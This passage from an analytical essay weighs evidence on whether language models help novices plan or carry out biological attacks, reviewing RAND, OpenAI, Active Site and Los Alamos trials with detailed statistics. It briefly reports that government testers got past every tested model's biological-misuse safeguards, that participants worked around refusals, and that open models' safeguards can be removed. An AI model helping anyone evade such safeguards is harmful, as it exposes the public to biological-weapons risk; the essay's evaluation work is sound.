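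Their main criticism was that the tests barely covered the physical obstacles that sceptics consider most important, namely the need for manual skill and for a laboratory that is expensive to equip and hard to assemble unnoticed. A trial in which people write plans cannot measure manual skill, and it can test only their plans for setting up a laboratory. Ho and Berg thought sceptics might be exaggerating both obstacles, because virologists do not rank manual skill far above other difficulties and many people already have access to laboratories. But the companies' tests could not show whether sceptics were exaggerating.

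They also objected that outsiders mostly had to take the companies' word for the results. Developers have a reason to test too little or play down what they find, since a worrying result means more work and delay. Sceptics of the early attention suspect the opposite, that companies gain from making their products sound powerful. But a company looking only for publicity would probably not inconvenience its paying customers as much as the safeguards do. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that Fable 5 switched users to a weaker model for a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions.

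Outside testing has helped. Before releasing Opus 4.5, Anthropic let the American and British government institutes test it for CBRN and other risks. The British institute's uplift result is especially valuable because it did not come from a company selling the model. But the institute's report describes trends across many systems and does not compare named developers, so readers cannot use it to check a particular company's figures.

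In one respect the problem is getting worse. Anthropic acknowledged in the Mythos Preview card that many of its objectively scored tests were no longer hard enough for the model, so the company's conclusions increasingly relied on subjective judgement. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of a later model, likewise found that most of the case for placing that model below CB-2 depended on human evaluators finding fault with its judgement and ideas. Anthropic also said that once it has adequate safeguards, it may go into less detail about whether a model has crossed a threshold, which could leave the public knowing less about whether the safeguards were necessary.

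### Scoring the forecast of 2023

The two to three years in Amodei's forecast ended between July 2025 and July 2026. The forecast combined several claims, and some proved more accurate than others.

| Part of the forecast | Evidence by July 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Models would keep improving quickly | Mythos Preview scored 2.6 times the expert average on the virology test | Met |
| They would supply knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere | People with models wrote better plans and protocols than people with the internet alone | Met on paper |
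| They would be able to fill in all the missing pieces | Every Opus 4 plan had critical failures, and nobody using Mythos Preview produced a complete protocol | Not shown |
| Many more people could then carry out a large-scale attack | Trials with novices had shown no significant gain across a whole laboratory workflow | Not shown |
| This would happen unless someone added safeguards | Leading developers added them, and no AI-enabled attack was known | Untestable for attacks |

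He deserves credit for the first two claims, because most specialists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey had expected slower progress. The third claim was the core of the warning, and the best evidence on it comes from his own company. In April 2026, three months before the prediction's final deadline, Anthropic still could not say whether its strongest model would significantly help people with basic training.

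That does not make him wrong, because he spoke of a "substantial risk", not a certainty. If he meant a 25% chance, he would have expected the missing pieces to probably stay missing. But he gave no number, so almost any outcome short of a long halt in AI progress would have been compatible with what he said.

The condition about safeguards is a weaker defence of the forecast than it first appears. Safeguards cannot explain the critical failures in the plans from Anthropic's trials, because those trials used models without safeguards. Safeguards might explain the absence of attacks, but the AI Security Institute found ways past those of every system it tested. Its experts needed ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to get past those of another model released six months later.

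Openly released models provide another partial check because users can remove their safeguards. The institute cited outside estimates that these models were four to eight months behind the best closed models. If that lag also holds for biology, unprotected models as capable as the best closed models of July 2025 would have become available between November 2025 and March 2026. The lack of a known attack since then is mildly reassuring, but it could mean either that the models are still inadequate or that very few people want to try.

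### Being right and being justified

Whether the early warnings about AI-enabled biological weapons were justified depends on what the people giving them knew at the time, and on whether they would have said something different if the danger had been absent. A doctor who tells every patient with a headache that they have a brain tumour will occasionally be right. A scan that confirms the tumour does not make the diagnosis a good one, because the doctor would have said the same to a healthy patient.

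The MIT classroom exercise fails that test because its result would have been much the same either way, and the better models of 2025 do not make it good evidence. Amodei's warning had firmer grounds because Anthropic's testers had seen larger models do better. If they had seen no improvement, he would have had much less reason to expect later models to supply the missing pieces.

Extrapolating from AI progress worked well for predicting test scores and help with written plans, so later results justify trusting it more on those subjects than in 2023. They do not yet justify the same trust on attacks, because that part of the prediction remains unconfirmed.

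The UK government conceded in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the earlier discussion was "often driven by speculation and a lack of rigorous evidence". Yet the institute whose figures it was announcing existed because Britain had acted on that speculation in 2023. Setting up a testing body was a reasonable response to a weakly supported warning, and would have been even if the tests had found nothing. More burdensome proposals of that time, such as making developers liable for catastrophes, were not reasonable on such weak evidence. If lawmakers had adopted them in 2023, it would have been luck that the 2025 protocol result later supported their decision.

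Ho and Berg applied similar reasoning to Anthropic. They did not think the company's tests were strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but they considered the ASL-3 protections largely justified because the tests left the danger plausible. Anthropic could also reverse the decision. If a later trial showed that Opus 4 had never been dangerous, adding the safeguards in May 2025 would still have been reasonable.

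## What the null results of early 2024 could and could not show

People who think attention ran ahead of the evidence say the controlled studies of January 2024 were the first fair test of the warnings and found nothing. Defenders of early action reply that the studies used models from 2023, while the warnings were about later ones. Others object that the studies were too small to detect anything but a very large effect. The studies' designs and numbers settle part of this dispute.

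### RAND's fifteen teams

Mouton and colleagues asked whether the LLMs of summer 2023 helped people plan a biological attack better than they could with the internet alone. Each of their four scenarios had a different attacker: a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilise a region, and a private military company. Three teams of three people worked on each scenario. One team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two LLMs, which RAND identified only as A and B. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it.

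Eight judges, four with expertise in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They worked separately at first, then met for two days to discuss their disagreements before giving final scores. Each plan received one score for biological feasibility and one for operational feasibility. Its overall score, called viability, was the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product), which is lower than the ordinary average when the two scores differ. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, so its viability was 2.37 rather than 2.88.

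| Main teams | Biological feasibility | Operational feasibility | Viability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only (4 teams) | 4.13 | 3.06 | 3.52 |
| Internet and model A (4 teams) | 3.63 | 3.94 | 3.64 |
| Internet and model B (4 teams) | 3.13 | 2.81 | 2.96 |
| All teams with a model (8 teams) | 3.38 | 3.38 | 3.30 |

Teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than teams with only the internet. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. The largest gain was 0.88 points, in operational planning with model A, but it was not significant either (p = 0.14). In biology, teams with either model did worse than the internet-only teams.

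The teams' comments suggest some reasons. Model A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to ordinary searches. Model B answered more readily, but it was slow and its users had to check its answers. Users' impressions of a model also seem to be a poor guide to how much it helps them, since one team told the researchers that it had got the information it needed from model B and then received the lowest viability score of the 12.

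RAND added three teams to one of the scenarios, all with access to a model. Two had relevant operational experience but little knowledge of biology or LLMs, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third was highly experienced with LLMs but not with biology or operations, and it scored 5.24, the highest in the study. Mouton and colleagues attributed that score mainly to diligent reading of scientific papers, not to the model. Only four judges scored this plan, and they skipped the formal discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Subtracting half a point would put the team at about 4.7, below the best main team's 5.11.

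These extra teams had no internet-only counterparts, so their scores cannot show how much a model helps people who know little biology. The main teams were supposed to include someone with relevant biological experience. RAND's comparison therefore provides little evidence about novices, who were the focus of many of the warnings in 2023.

No plan reached the satisfactory range of 7 to 9. This finding is separate from the null result and is reassuring about the models of the time, but only 11 teams had a model. Even if 20% of such teams could produce a satisfactory plan, there would be a 9% chance that none of the 11 did.

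Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the LLMs they tested. They said they had not measured how far beyond, so the next models might have been capable of it, or LLMs might never be. They offered three possible explanations for the null result: the participants may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers, the exercise may have been too limited to allow a viable plan, or planning an attack may be very hard. They acknowledged that the first two could have produced a null result even if the models were dangerous.

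### What the control group changed

RAND's interim report of 16 October 2023 had given a more worrying impression. According to Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, which reproduces part of RAND's summary, the LLMs had not given explicit instructions for making a weapon but had offered guidance that could help someone plan an attack. RAND left it to future research to determine how much this guidance would matter in practice.

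The final report describes similar troubling conversations, but by then the researchers had compared the plans and found that the conversations generally repeated information already on the internet. They called such answers "unfortunate" and found none that were "harmful", a word they kept for answers that could substantially increase the danger an attacker poses.

The interim report carefully described its limits. But anyone who read only the troubling conversations in October could not have known that teams with a model would do no better than teams without one.

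### OpenAI's hundred participants

Six days after RAND's report, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a study with more people and much shorter tasks. The participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 as well as the internet. The other half had only the internet, and could be disqualified for using a generative AI model.

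The participants worked alone for up to five hours on five research tasks, one for each stage from choosing an agent to releasing it. Each task involved a different agent, so that nobody would learn a complete process. Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded the time taken and asked participants how difficult they found each task.

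With GPT-4, the experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. OpenAI reported that none of these differences was statistically significant. It found no sign that GPT-4 saved time or led to more original answers.

The experts, working under supervision at a secure site, had a research version of the model that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. The study therefore cannot show whether the experts gained more because they knew more biology or because their model was more willing to answer. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25. Their small gain is a poor guide to what a novice could do with a model without safeguards.

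OpenAI suggested that its unrestricted model, larger sample, and different tasks and scoring might help explain why its results looked less reassuring than RAND's. The two studies do not contradict each other. RAND's teams had weeks to write a whole plan, which gave them plenty of time to find material without a model. OpenAI's participants spent 20 to 30 minutes on each question, so a quick, well-organised answer may have helped them more.

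### How large an effect the studies could detect

Whether a study can detect an effect depends on the size of the effect, the number of participants and how much their scores vary. Researchers often express the effect's size in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their average. The table uses the usual 5% significance threshold for a single comparison with 25 people in each group, as in OpenAI's study.

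| Real difference, in standard deviations | Share of the AI group above the control group's average | Power with 25 people per group | People per group needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 58% | 11% | 394 |
| 0.4 | 66% | 28% | 100 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 41% | 64 |
| 0.8 | 79% | 79% | 26 |
| 1.0 | 84% | 93% | 17 |

With 25 people per group, a study is likely to detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. If scores on one of OpenAI's tasks had a standard deviation of two points, for example, GPT-4 would have had to raise the average by about 1.6 points to have a good chance of producing a significant result. OpenAI acknowledged that its study could detect only very large effects.

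The RAND study had just 12 main teams. Mouton and colleagues wrote that they could have detected a change of about 1.0 point in viability, but that was roughly the smallest observed gap that would have counted as significant. If the models had really improved plans by one point, the result would have fallen short of significance about half the time. For 80% power, the real gain would have had to be about 1.4 points. They thought that confirming a difference as small as 0.22 points would take a sample ten times as large, but by the standard formula it would take about sixteen times as many teams.

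RAND's published scores can also be used to calculate a 95% confidence interval, the range of real effects that fit the data reasonably well. For the two models together, it runs from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. An average gain of a full point is therefore unlikely, a conclusion that can't be drawn from "no significant difference" alone. But a gain of half a point remains quite possible, and the interval for model A alone, with only four teams, extends to a gain of about two points. On RAND's scale, two points separate a plan that needs substantial revision from one with several modest flaws.

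### How far a null result should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Take someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that LLMs give real uplift, and who then hears of a null result from a study with 30% power. That is about the power of OpenAI's design against a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. Now imagine 1,000 such situations. In 500 of them the models help, and the study misses the effect in 70% of those, or 350. In the other 500 the models don't help, and the study correctly finds nothing in 95%, or 475. A null result therefore turns up 825 times, and the models help in 350 of those cases:

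0.5 × 0.70 ÷ (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.42

The person should now put the chance at 42%, down from 50%. The same method gives the other figures below.

| Belief in uplift before the study | After a null result, 30% power | After a null result, 80% power | After a significant result, 30% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 2% | 40% |
| 50% | 42% | 17% | 86% |
| 90% | 87% | 65% | 98% |

A sceptic who starts at 10% and a worried official who starts at 90% will still disagree almost completely after a weak null result, and both can be reasonable. A small study can also raise concern much more than it can reduce it. With 30% power, a significant result would have raised the estimate of someone who started at 50% by 36 points, whereas a null result lowers it by 8.

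Two such null results would lower a belief of 50% to 35% if the studies were independent. RAND's and OpenAI's were only partly independent, because for RAND's study Mouton and colleagues drew 18 of their 45 participants and two of their judges from Gryphon Scientific, which also designed and graded OpenAI's tasks. Although both results are called null, RAND's teams did slightly worse with a model, while OpenAI's experts did better, and people disagreed about whether the experts' gain should have counted as significant.

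### Did OpenAI correct away a real effect?

The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely one of them is to look significant by chance. With 20 independent tests at the 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. OpenAI had five measures, five tasks and two groups of participants, which makes 50 possible comparisons. Correcting for all of them would lower the threshold from 5% to 0.1%.

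OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, without correcting for multiple comparisons. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, based his objection on that footnote. He argued that the correction makes sense when researchers search through many unrelated results without a clear hypothesis, but that OpenAI had an obvious question from the start, whether an LLM makes people more accurate. He thought the company had used the wrong test, probably by accident, and had understated the risk.

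Marcus is right about the main question. OpenAI built the study to find out whether GPT-4 improved people's work, and adding up the five tasks reduces the noise in each person's score. The Bonferroni correction is also stricter than necessary when results tend to move together, as accuracy and completeness would. But a test chosen after seeing the data is weaker evidence than one chosen in advance, and OpenAI had several plausible totals to choose from. Marcus wanted a larger group of experts and a single preregistered test.

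Some of his other arguments are weaker. He noted that on each of the five tasks, more experts with GPT-4 than without it scored at least 8 out of 10, and he compared this with five coins all landing tails, a 1-in-32 chance. That comparison works only if the five results were independent, and they were not, because the same 50 people did all the tasks. If slightly better researchers happened to land in the GPT-4 group, they could have raised all five results at once.

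He also pointed out that four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score on one task, against one of the 25 without it, and suggested that GPT-4 might have made success there four times as likely. If GPT-4 made no difference and five people were going to succeed anyway, chance alone would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. He also picked out one task of five, which is the kind of selection the correction is meant to account for.

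If the experts' gain only just reached the 5% significance threshold, it would be at most about four times as likely with a real effect as without one. A reader who had thought a real effect 50% likely could raise that to 80% at most, and to less after allowing for the choice of test. OpenAI's result is best read as weak evidence that an unrestricted GPT-4 helped biologists answer questions. Any uplift was in finding information, among people who already had doctorates and laboratory experience, so the result doesn't confirm the fear about novices.

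Marcus added that nobody can prove a null hypothesis. That is strictly true, but a large study can show that any effect is too small to matter. To do that, researchers have to decide beforehand how large an effect would matter, and OpenAI admitted that nobody knew how large an increase in access to information would be dangerous.

OpenAI also questioned whether the usual significance threshold suits this kind of work. The threshold limits false alarms to 5%, but a study with 28% power misses a real effect 72% of the time, and missing a danger may do far more harm than a false alarm. Accepting false alarms 20% of the time would raise that study's power to about 55%. That would be sensible when deciding whether to run a bigger study, but not when deciding whether to restrict a technology, because one harmless model in five would be wrongly flagged as dangerous.

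### From "no significant difference" to "no risk"

The newsletter article *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* concluded from the results that GPT-4 "poses negligible additional risk" of someone building a biological weapon. Gizmodo, by contrast, reported the experts' 0.88-point gain as an 8.8% increase in accuracy "in creating a bioweapon", although the participants had only answered research questions.

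RAND's own wording also varied. The full report cautions that its results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". The abstract says that using existing LLMs did not measurably change the risk of an attack. *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), the RAND newsletter that announced the study, made the strongest claim, that the results suggested current LLMs "do not increase the operational risk". The study does not support that claim, because the teams only wrote plans and it was too small to have more than about a 50% chance of detecting a one-point improvement in them.

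In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that March, Walsh (2024) wrote that RAND and OpenAI might both have overstated their findings. RAND had tested planning and OpenAI had tested access to information, but both drew conclusions about threats. He suggested treating the studies more as help in designing better studies than as definitive answers. RAND had not named its models, for example, so nobody could repeat the test on the same ones or work out which features of a model mattered.

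Walsh also saw problems in reducing written answers to numbers. In OpenAI's scoring, a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, even if those were correct. A real attempt can fail this way, but the rule also meant that someone who made one early mistake could score about the same as someone who had found nothing. Comparing where participants went wrong might have shown which steps a model helped with, even though the total scores barely differed.

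People had some reason to feel reassured. RAND would probably have noticed if the LLMs of summer 2023 had already turned ordinary research teams into competent planners of biological attacks. The results are good evidence against the most dramatic claims about those models, at least with their safeguards on. They are much less reassuring about smaller effects, models without safeguards, or later models. DailyAI quotes Mouton as saying that current LLMs' failure to close the knowledge gap did not mean future ones would also fail.

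### What policy did next

Governments did not visibly change policy. Biological weapons remained part of American reporting requirements, British testing and the EU's new AI Act.

This was a reasonable response for inexpensive measures, whether or not officials had read the studies. In the earlier example of acting now or waiting, a government that saw a 10% chance of dangerous models expected to avoid $1 billion in losses by spending an extra $200 million. A weak null result, applied in full, would lower that chance to about 8% and the avoided losses to roughly $760 million, which is still more than the $200 million spent. The true adjustment should be even smaller, because the example concerned models two years away. By the same reasoning, the studies gave governments no grounds for adding more burdensome rules, and a small reason to add them more slowly.

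The obvious next step was a larger study. Walsh reported that OpenAI paid its experts $100 an hour. At that rate, 200 people working for five hours would cost $100,000 in fees. A sample of that size would give 80% power to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, according to the table above. OpenAI also had to pay for security, software and expert grading. Besides the cost, it had reason to keep the study small because every participant learned something about making biological threats.

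Walsh also worried about who would fund these studies. If companies fund studies of their own models, readers will suspect a conflict of interest, but a non-profit or a university may not get access to unreleased or unrestricted versions. A government institute with access to the models could avoid both problems. The consortium attached to the new American institute already had working groups on standards for this kind of research. Those groups were useful, but the first large trial of physical laboratory work came only later, with models from mid-2025.

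Two researchers from RAND and three from Johns Hopkins University wanted governments to move faster. In RAND's *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, they urged governments to clarify which risks deserved the most attention and what would count as adequate testing. OpenAI had meant its study to become a "tripwire" that would signal when a model needed more caution, but the company could not say how large an effect should prompt that caution. More than a year later, Righetti still found it unclear what companies' biological test results meant for the actual risk to society. Without an answer, governments could require tests but would not know which results should lead them to tighten or relax their rules.

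## Whether high test scores carry over to the laboratory

By 2025 language models were beating virologists on written questions about laboratory problems, but it was unclear how much they could help a beginner at the bench. METR (2026), a research group that helped run the largest laboratory trial so far, asked whether novices could use AI to do laboratory tasks they otherwise couldn't. Two studies from February 2026 seem to give different answers. In one, novices with LLMs did far better than novices with only the internet on biology problems they could solve at a computer. In the other, novices with LLMs did no better at completing a sequence of laboratory tasks.

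### Novices and models on computer-based tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave eight difficult tests to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between using LLMs and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did a single long task, with or without LLMs. Participants with LLMs could switch between models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

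Zhang and colleagues report that LLMs made novices 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio, which slightly overstates the gain. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The effect is still large, and far clearer than what RAND or OpenAI found with 2023 models.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with LLMs and 5% without. On a similar test about human pathogens, they scored 41% with LLMs and 10% without. Experts who had the internet but no LLM scored 22% on the first test and 31% on the second. Novices with LLMs beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On the fourth, about molecular biology, the novices scored 25% and the experts 33%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so extra time may explain some of the novices' lead. All the scores on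 short questions came from the same ten people, and another ten might have used the models quite differently.

The models usually scored higher alone than when novices used them. On the molecular biology test, LLMs alone scored 49%, almost twice as much as novices using them. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, LLMs alone scored 61% and novices using them scored 42%. Participants clearly beat the models on only one test, a very hard general exam, and a few had found its questions posted in full online. Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data for that test early.

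The novices seem to have trusted the models too little. More than 80% of those with LLMs tried to check the answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when different models disagreed. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Someone who knows little biology has no good way to tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so checking can lead them to reject a correct one.

Novices using the models scored higher than novices using only the internet, which shows real uplift on knowledge and reasoning. They still scored lower than the models alone, so a model's test score overstates what a novice gets out of it. Uplift could therefore grow without any new model, as people learn to use the existing ones better. But trusting a model more helps only when it is usually right, and in a laboratory someone who follows wrong advice may lose days before noticing.

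LLMs may mainly help people find specialised knowledge, and add little once they have it. When Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the key scientific paper for a long virology design task, the advantage of using LLMs disappeared. Novices scored 53% with LLMs and 58% without. The evidence for this is thin, because they accidentally left out part of the instructions for that task and some models refused to help with it.

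Almost 90% of the participants with LLMs gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that safeguards hardly hinder this kind of use. That conclusion goes too far, because many of the test questions are ones a student might ask, and only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had just given its stronger protections.

### The Active Site trial

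In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested physical laboratory work by 153 people in the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from a biological field. Each participant had about 156 hours in a fully equipped laboratory, spread over 39 four-hour sessions during eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

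All 153 participants had four hours of training in how to use an LLM and were then randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 77 could use LLMs and the internet, while the other 76 participants could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The LLM group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

The five tasks were handling small volumes of liquid accurately, keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring a quantity of RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence, a safe stand-in for the essential steps in making a virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and chose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff gave no technical help. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. Hong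 and colleagues had registered their main measure of success before the work began.

The table gives the number of people who succeeded. Some of the counts follow from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues published.

| Task | LLM group (77 people) | Internet group (76 people) | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
| Liquid handling | 63 (81.8%) | 59 (77.6%) | 1.05 |
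| Cell culture (core) | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) | 1.25 |
| DNA assembly (core) | 12 (15.6%) | 14 (18.4%) | 0.85 |
| Virus production (core) | 14 (18.2%) | 9 (11.8%) | 1.54 |
| RNA measurement | 8 (10.4%) | 5 (6.6%) | 1.58 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. So few people finished that one or two lucky participants could change the main result, as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains. Two more successes in the LLM group would have raised its rate to 7.8%, above the internet group's.

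Cell culture came closest to statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 63% of the internet group, and that difference was significant (p = 0.025). The LLM group also succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts.

This result is the best sign in the trial that LLMs help with physical work, but there are three reasons to discount it. Hong and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit, and two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values. Leaving out people who dropped out can undo some of the balance from random assignment. And with five tasks, one may look promising by chance.

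Access to an LLM mattered about as much for cell culture as participants' own ability did. The LLM group's odds of success were 1.8 times those of the internet group. In either group, someone who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning had odds about 1.9 times as high.

Hong and colleagues also broke the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The LLM group was ahead at 21 of them, all except the final step of DNA assembly. Their statistical model put the probability that LLMs helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The count of 21 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people appear at every step and a group that starts ahead tends to stay ahead. Partial progress still matters for judging risk, because the participants had to stop after eight weeks and a real attacker would not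 have to.

### What the estimate rules out

To learn more from so few successes, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they had registered in advance. They estimated that an LLM makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. If the statistical model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and about an 86% chance that it is above 1.

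Suppose 20% of novices could complete a task with the internet alone. With an LLM, about 15% would complete it at the bottom of the interval, 28% at the central estimate, and 52% at the top. The LLMs of mid-2025 therefore probably did not triple novices' chances at a typical task, and a tenfold increase is very unlikely. But they may have more than doubled those chances, made no difference, or slightly reduced them.

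The limit applies to a typical task. The results for particular tasks are less certain, and for virus production alone the confidence interval runs from 0.72 to 3.29. Small gains can also compound, as in the risk chain. A ratio of 1.4 at each of three independent tasks would make people about 2.7 times as likely to complete all three. The trial gives little support for so large a gain. The same statistical model estimates a ratio of 1.32 for the whole core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The ratio is presumably this low in part because DNA assembly showed no gain.

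Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the LLM group would finish the core sequence. Even the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues, who were also far too optimistic, expected lower rates. Actual completion rates were near 6%, which gave the trial only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By the method used above for the 2024 studies, someone who had thought a doubling 50% likely should now put it at about 40%, and someone who had thought a tripling 50% likely should put it at about 22%.

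Other limits of the trial made success easier in some ways and harder in others than in a real attempt. Participants did not have to obtain equipment or materials, or combine the separate tasks into one project, so the trial left out some of the hardest parts. They also scored well above average on the reasoning test. But they could not study at home or ask an expert, and they worked to a deadline. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

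The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, partly funded the trial and had a representative on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues write that the funders commented on parts of the design but had no authority over it. Registering the main outcome in advance and judging samples blind also left little room for funders to influence the results.

### Ten people at Los Alamos

A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, produced a more worrying pattern, but from much weaker data. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, by Romero-Severson and three colleagues, describes how ten employees with no wet-lab experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a protein, a common three-day exercise. Five had OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with o1 completed the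 exercise on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

If o1 made no difference and four of the ten were going to succeed anyway, at least three of them would land in the o1 group by chance about 26% of the time. Specialists also helped people who got stuck, which makes it harder to tell how much o1 helped. After a second attempt, four of the five in the o1 group had succeeded. The paper reports three out of five for the internet group, but its account of the two attempts adds up to only two successes.

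The pilot is more useful for what the researchers observed. An earlier version of ChatGPT, which volunteers could talk to and show video, kept giving instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. The o1 model didn't have this problem, but its long answers slowed people down. A written test would not have revealed either fault, because both appeared only when people were working at the machines.

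Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that such studies should abandon statistical significance and record in detail how people use the model. They also recommended tasks so hard that almost nobody in the control group could finish. Active Site's experience shows the risk of such tasks. They can reveal a large effect, but when the effect is modest, hardly anyone in either group finishes and the comparison shows little. Splitting a task into separate segments, which Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggested, works better, and Hong and colleagues got their most informative results by counting steps.

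### What a written test leaves out

Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between test scores and laboratory results. The first is that experts write the test questions, using technical language and including the details that matter. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, work out which details are relevant, describe them, and then judge whether the answer makes sense. The novice may therefore never ask a question that the model could have answered.

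Errors also add up over a long project. If each of ten separate pieces of advice is 90% likely to be correct, the chance that all ten are correct is 35%. An expert would catch some of the errors. Joe Torres, who helped lead the trial, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that LLMs would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

The other explanation is that participants did not know how to use the models well. Four in ten people in the LLM group never uploaded a picture of their work, although the models could interpret images. Yet Hong and colleagues found no significant link between how much people used the models and whether they succeeded at cell culture, whereas the AI Security Institute had reported that novices who used models more were more likely to succeed. The two findings may not conflict, because the interval in Active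 Site's trial was wide enough to include a substantial benefit from heavier use.

By the eighth week of the trial, participants in the LLM group had become less confident that the models were helping, while those in the internet group had become more convinced that an LLM would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, which makes sense for skills that are easier to copy from a video than from text.

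### Why most people failed at DNA assembly

Active Site's original data seemed to show that people failed at DNA assembly because of the physical work. Of the 60 people in the LLM group who requested materials, 56 appeared to have asked for the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, revises that explanation. It reconstructs what participants did from their notebooks and chat transcripts.

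Many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore counted what each person used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven people had used the wrong pieces, and another four had combined the right pieces with a method that could not work. That left 29 people who could have succeeded.

| What happened in the LLM group | People |
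|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces or an unworkable method | 31 |
| Used a workable combination and method but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Among people with a workable plan, then, the success rate was 41% (12 of 29) rather than the 21% (12 of 56) that the original coding implied. Choosing the pieces takes no manual skill and can be done entirely at a computer, so a model with high test scores should help most with this kind of problem. But according to Rodriguez and colleagues, the transcripts show that the LLMs often gave incorrect advice.

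Wrong advice therefore explains part of the failure, though it is hard to tell how much. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the 41% rate of those who chose correctly, about 25 would have completed the task. That is 32% of the LLM group, twice the actual share. But the people who chose correctly may have been more capable in general, in which case the estimate is too high. Some participants also asked poor questions, which the models of mid-2025 handled badly. The physical work was an obstacle too, since 17 people had a workable plan and still failed.

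Forecasts depend on why novices fail. A better chatbot could help them a great deal if they fail because the chatbot is wrong, but it may not help much if they fail because they lack hands-on practice. Rodriguez and colleagues compared the advice of newer models and report that those of 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes and cope much better with badly written questions. They conclude that future trials could find more uplift.

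That is a reasonable expectation, and a good argument against treating 5.2% as a lasting limit. But better advice from a model doesn't show how well people will do with it, because they still have to ask for the advice, believe it and carry it out. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices often scored far below the models available to them, even though the whole task took place on a screen.

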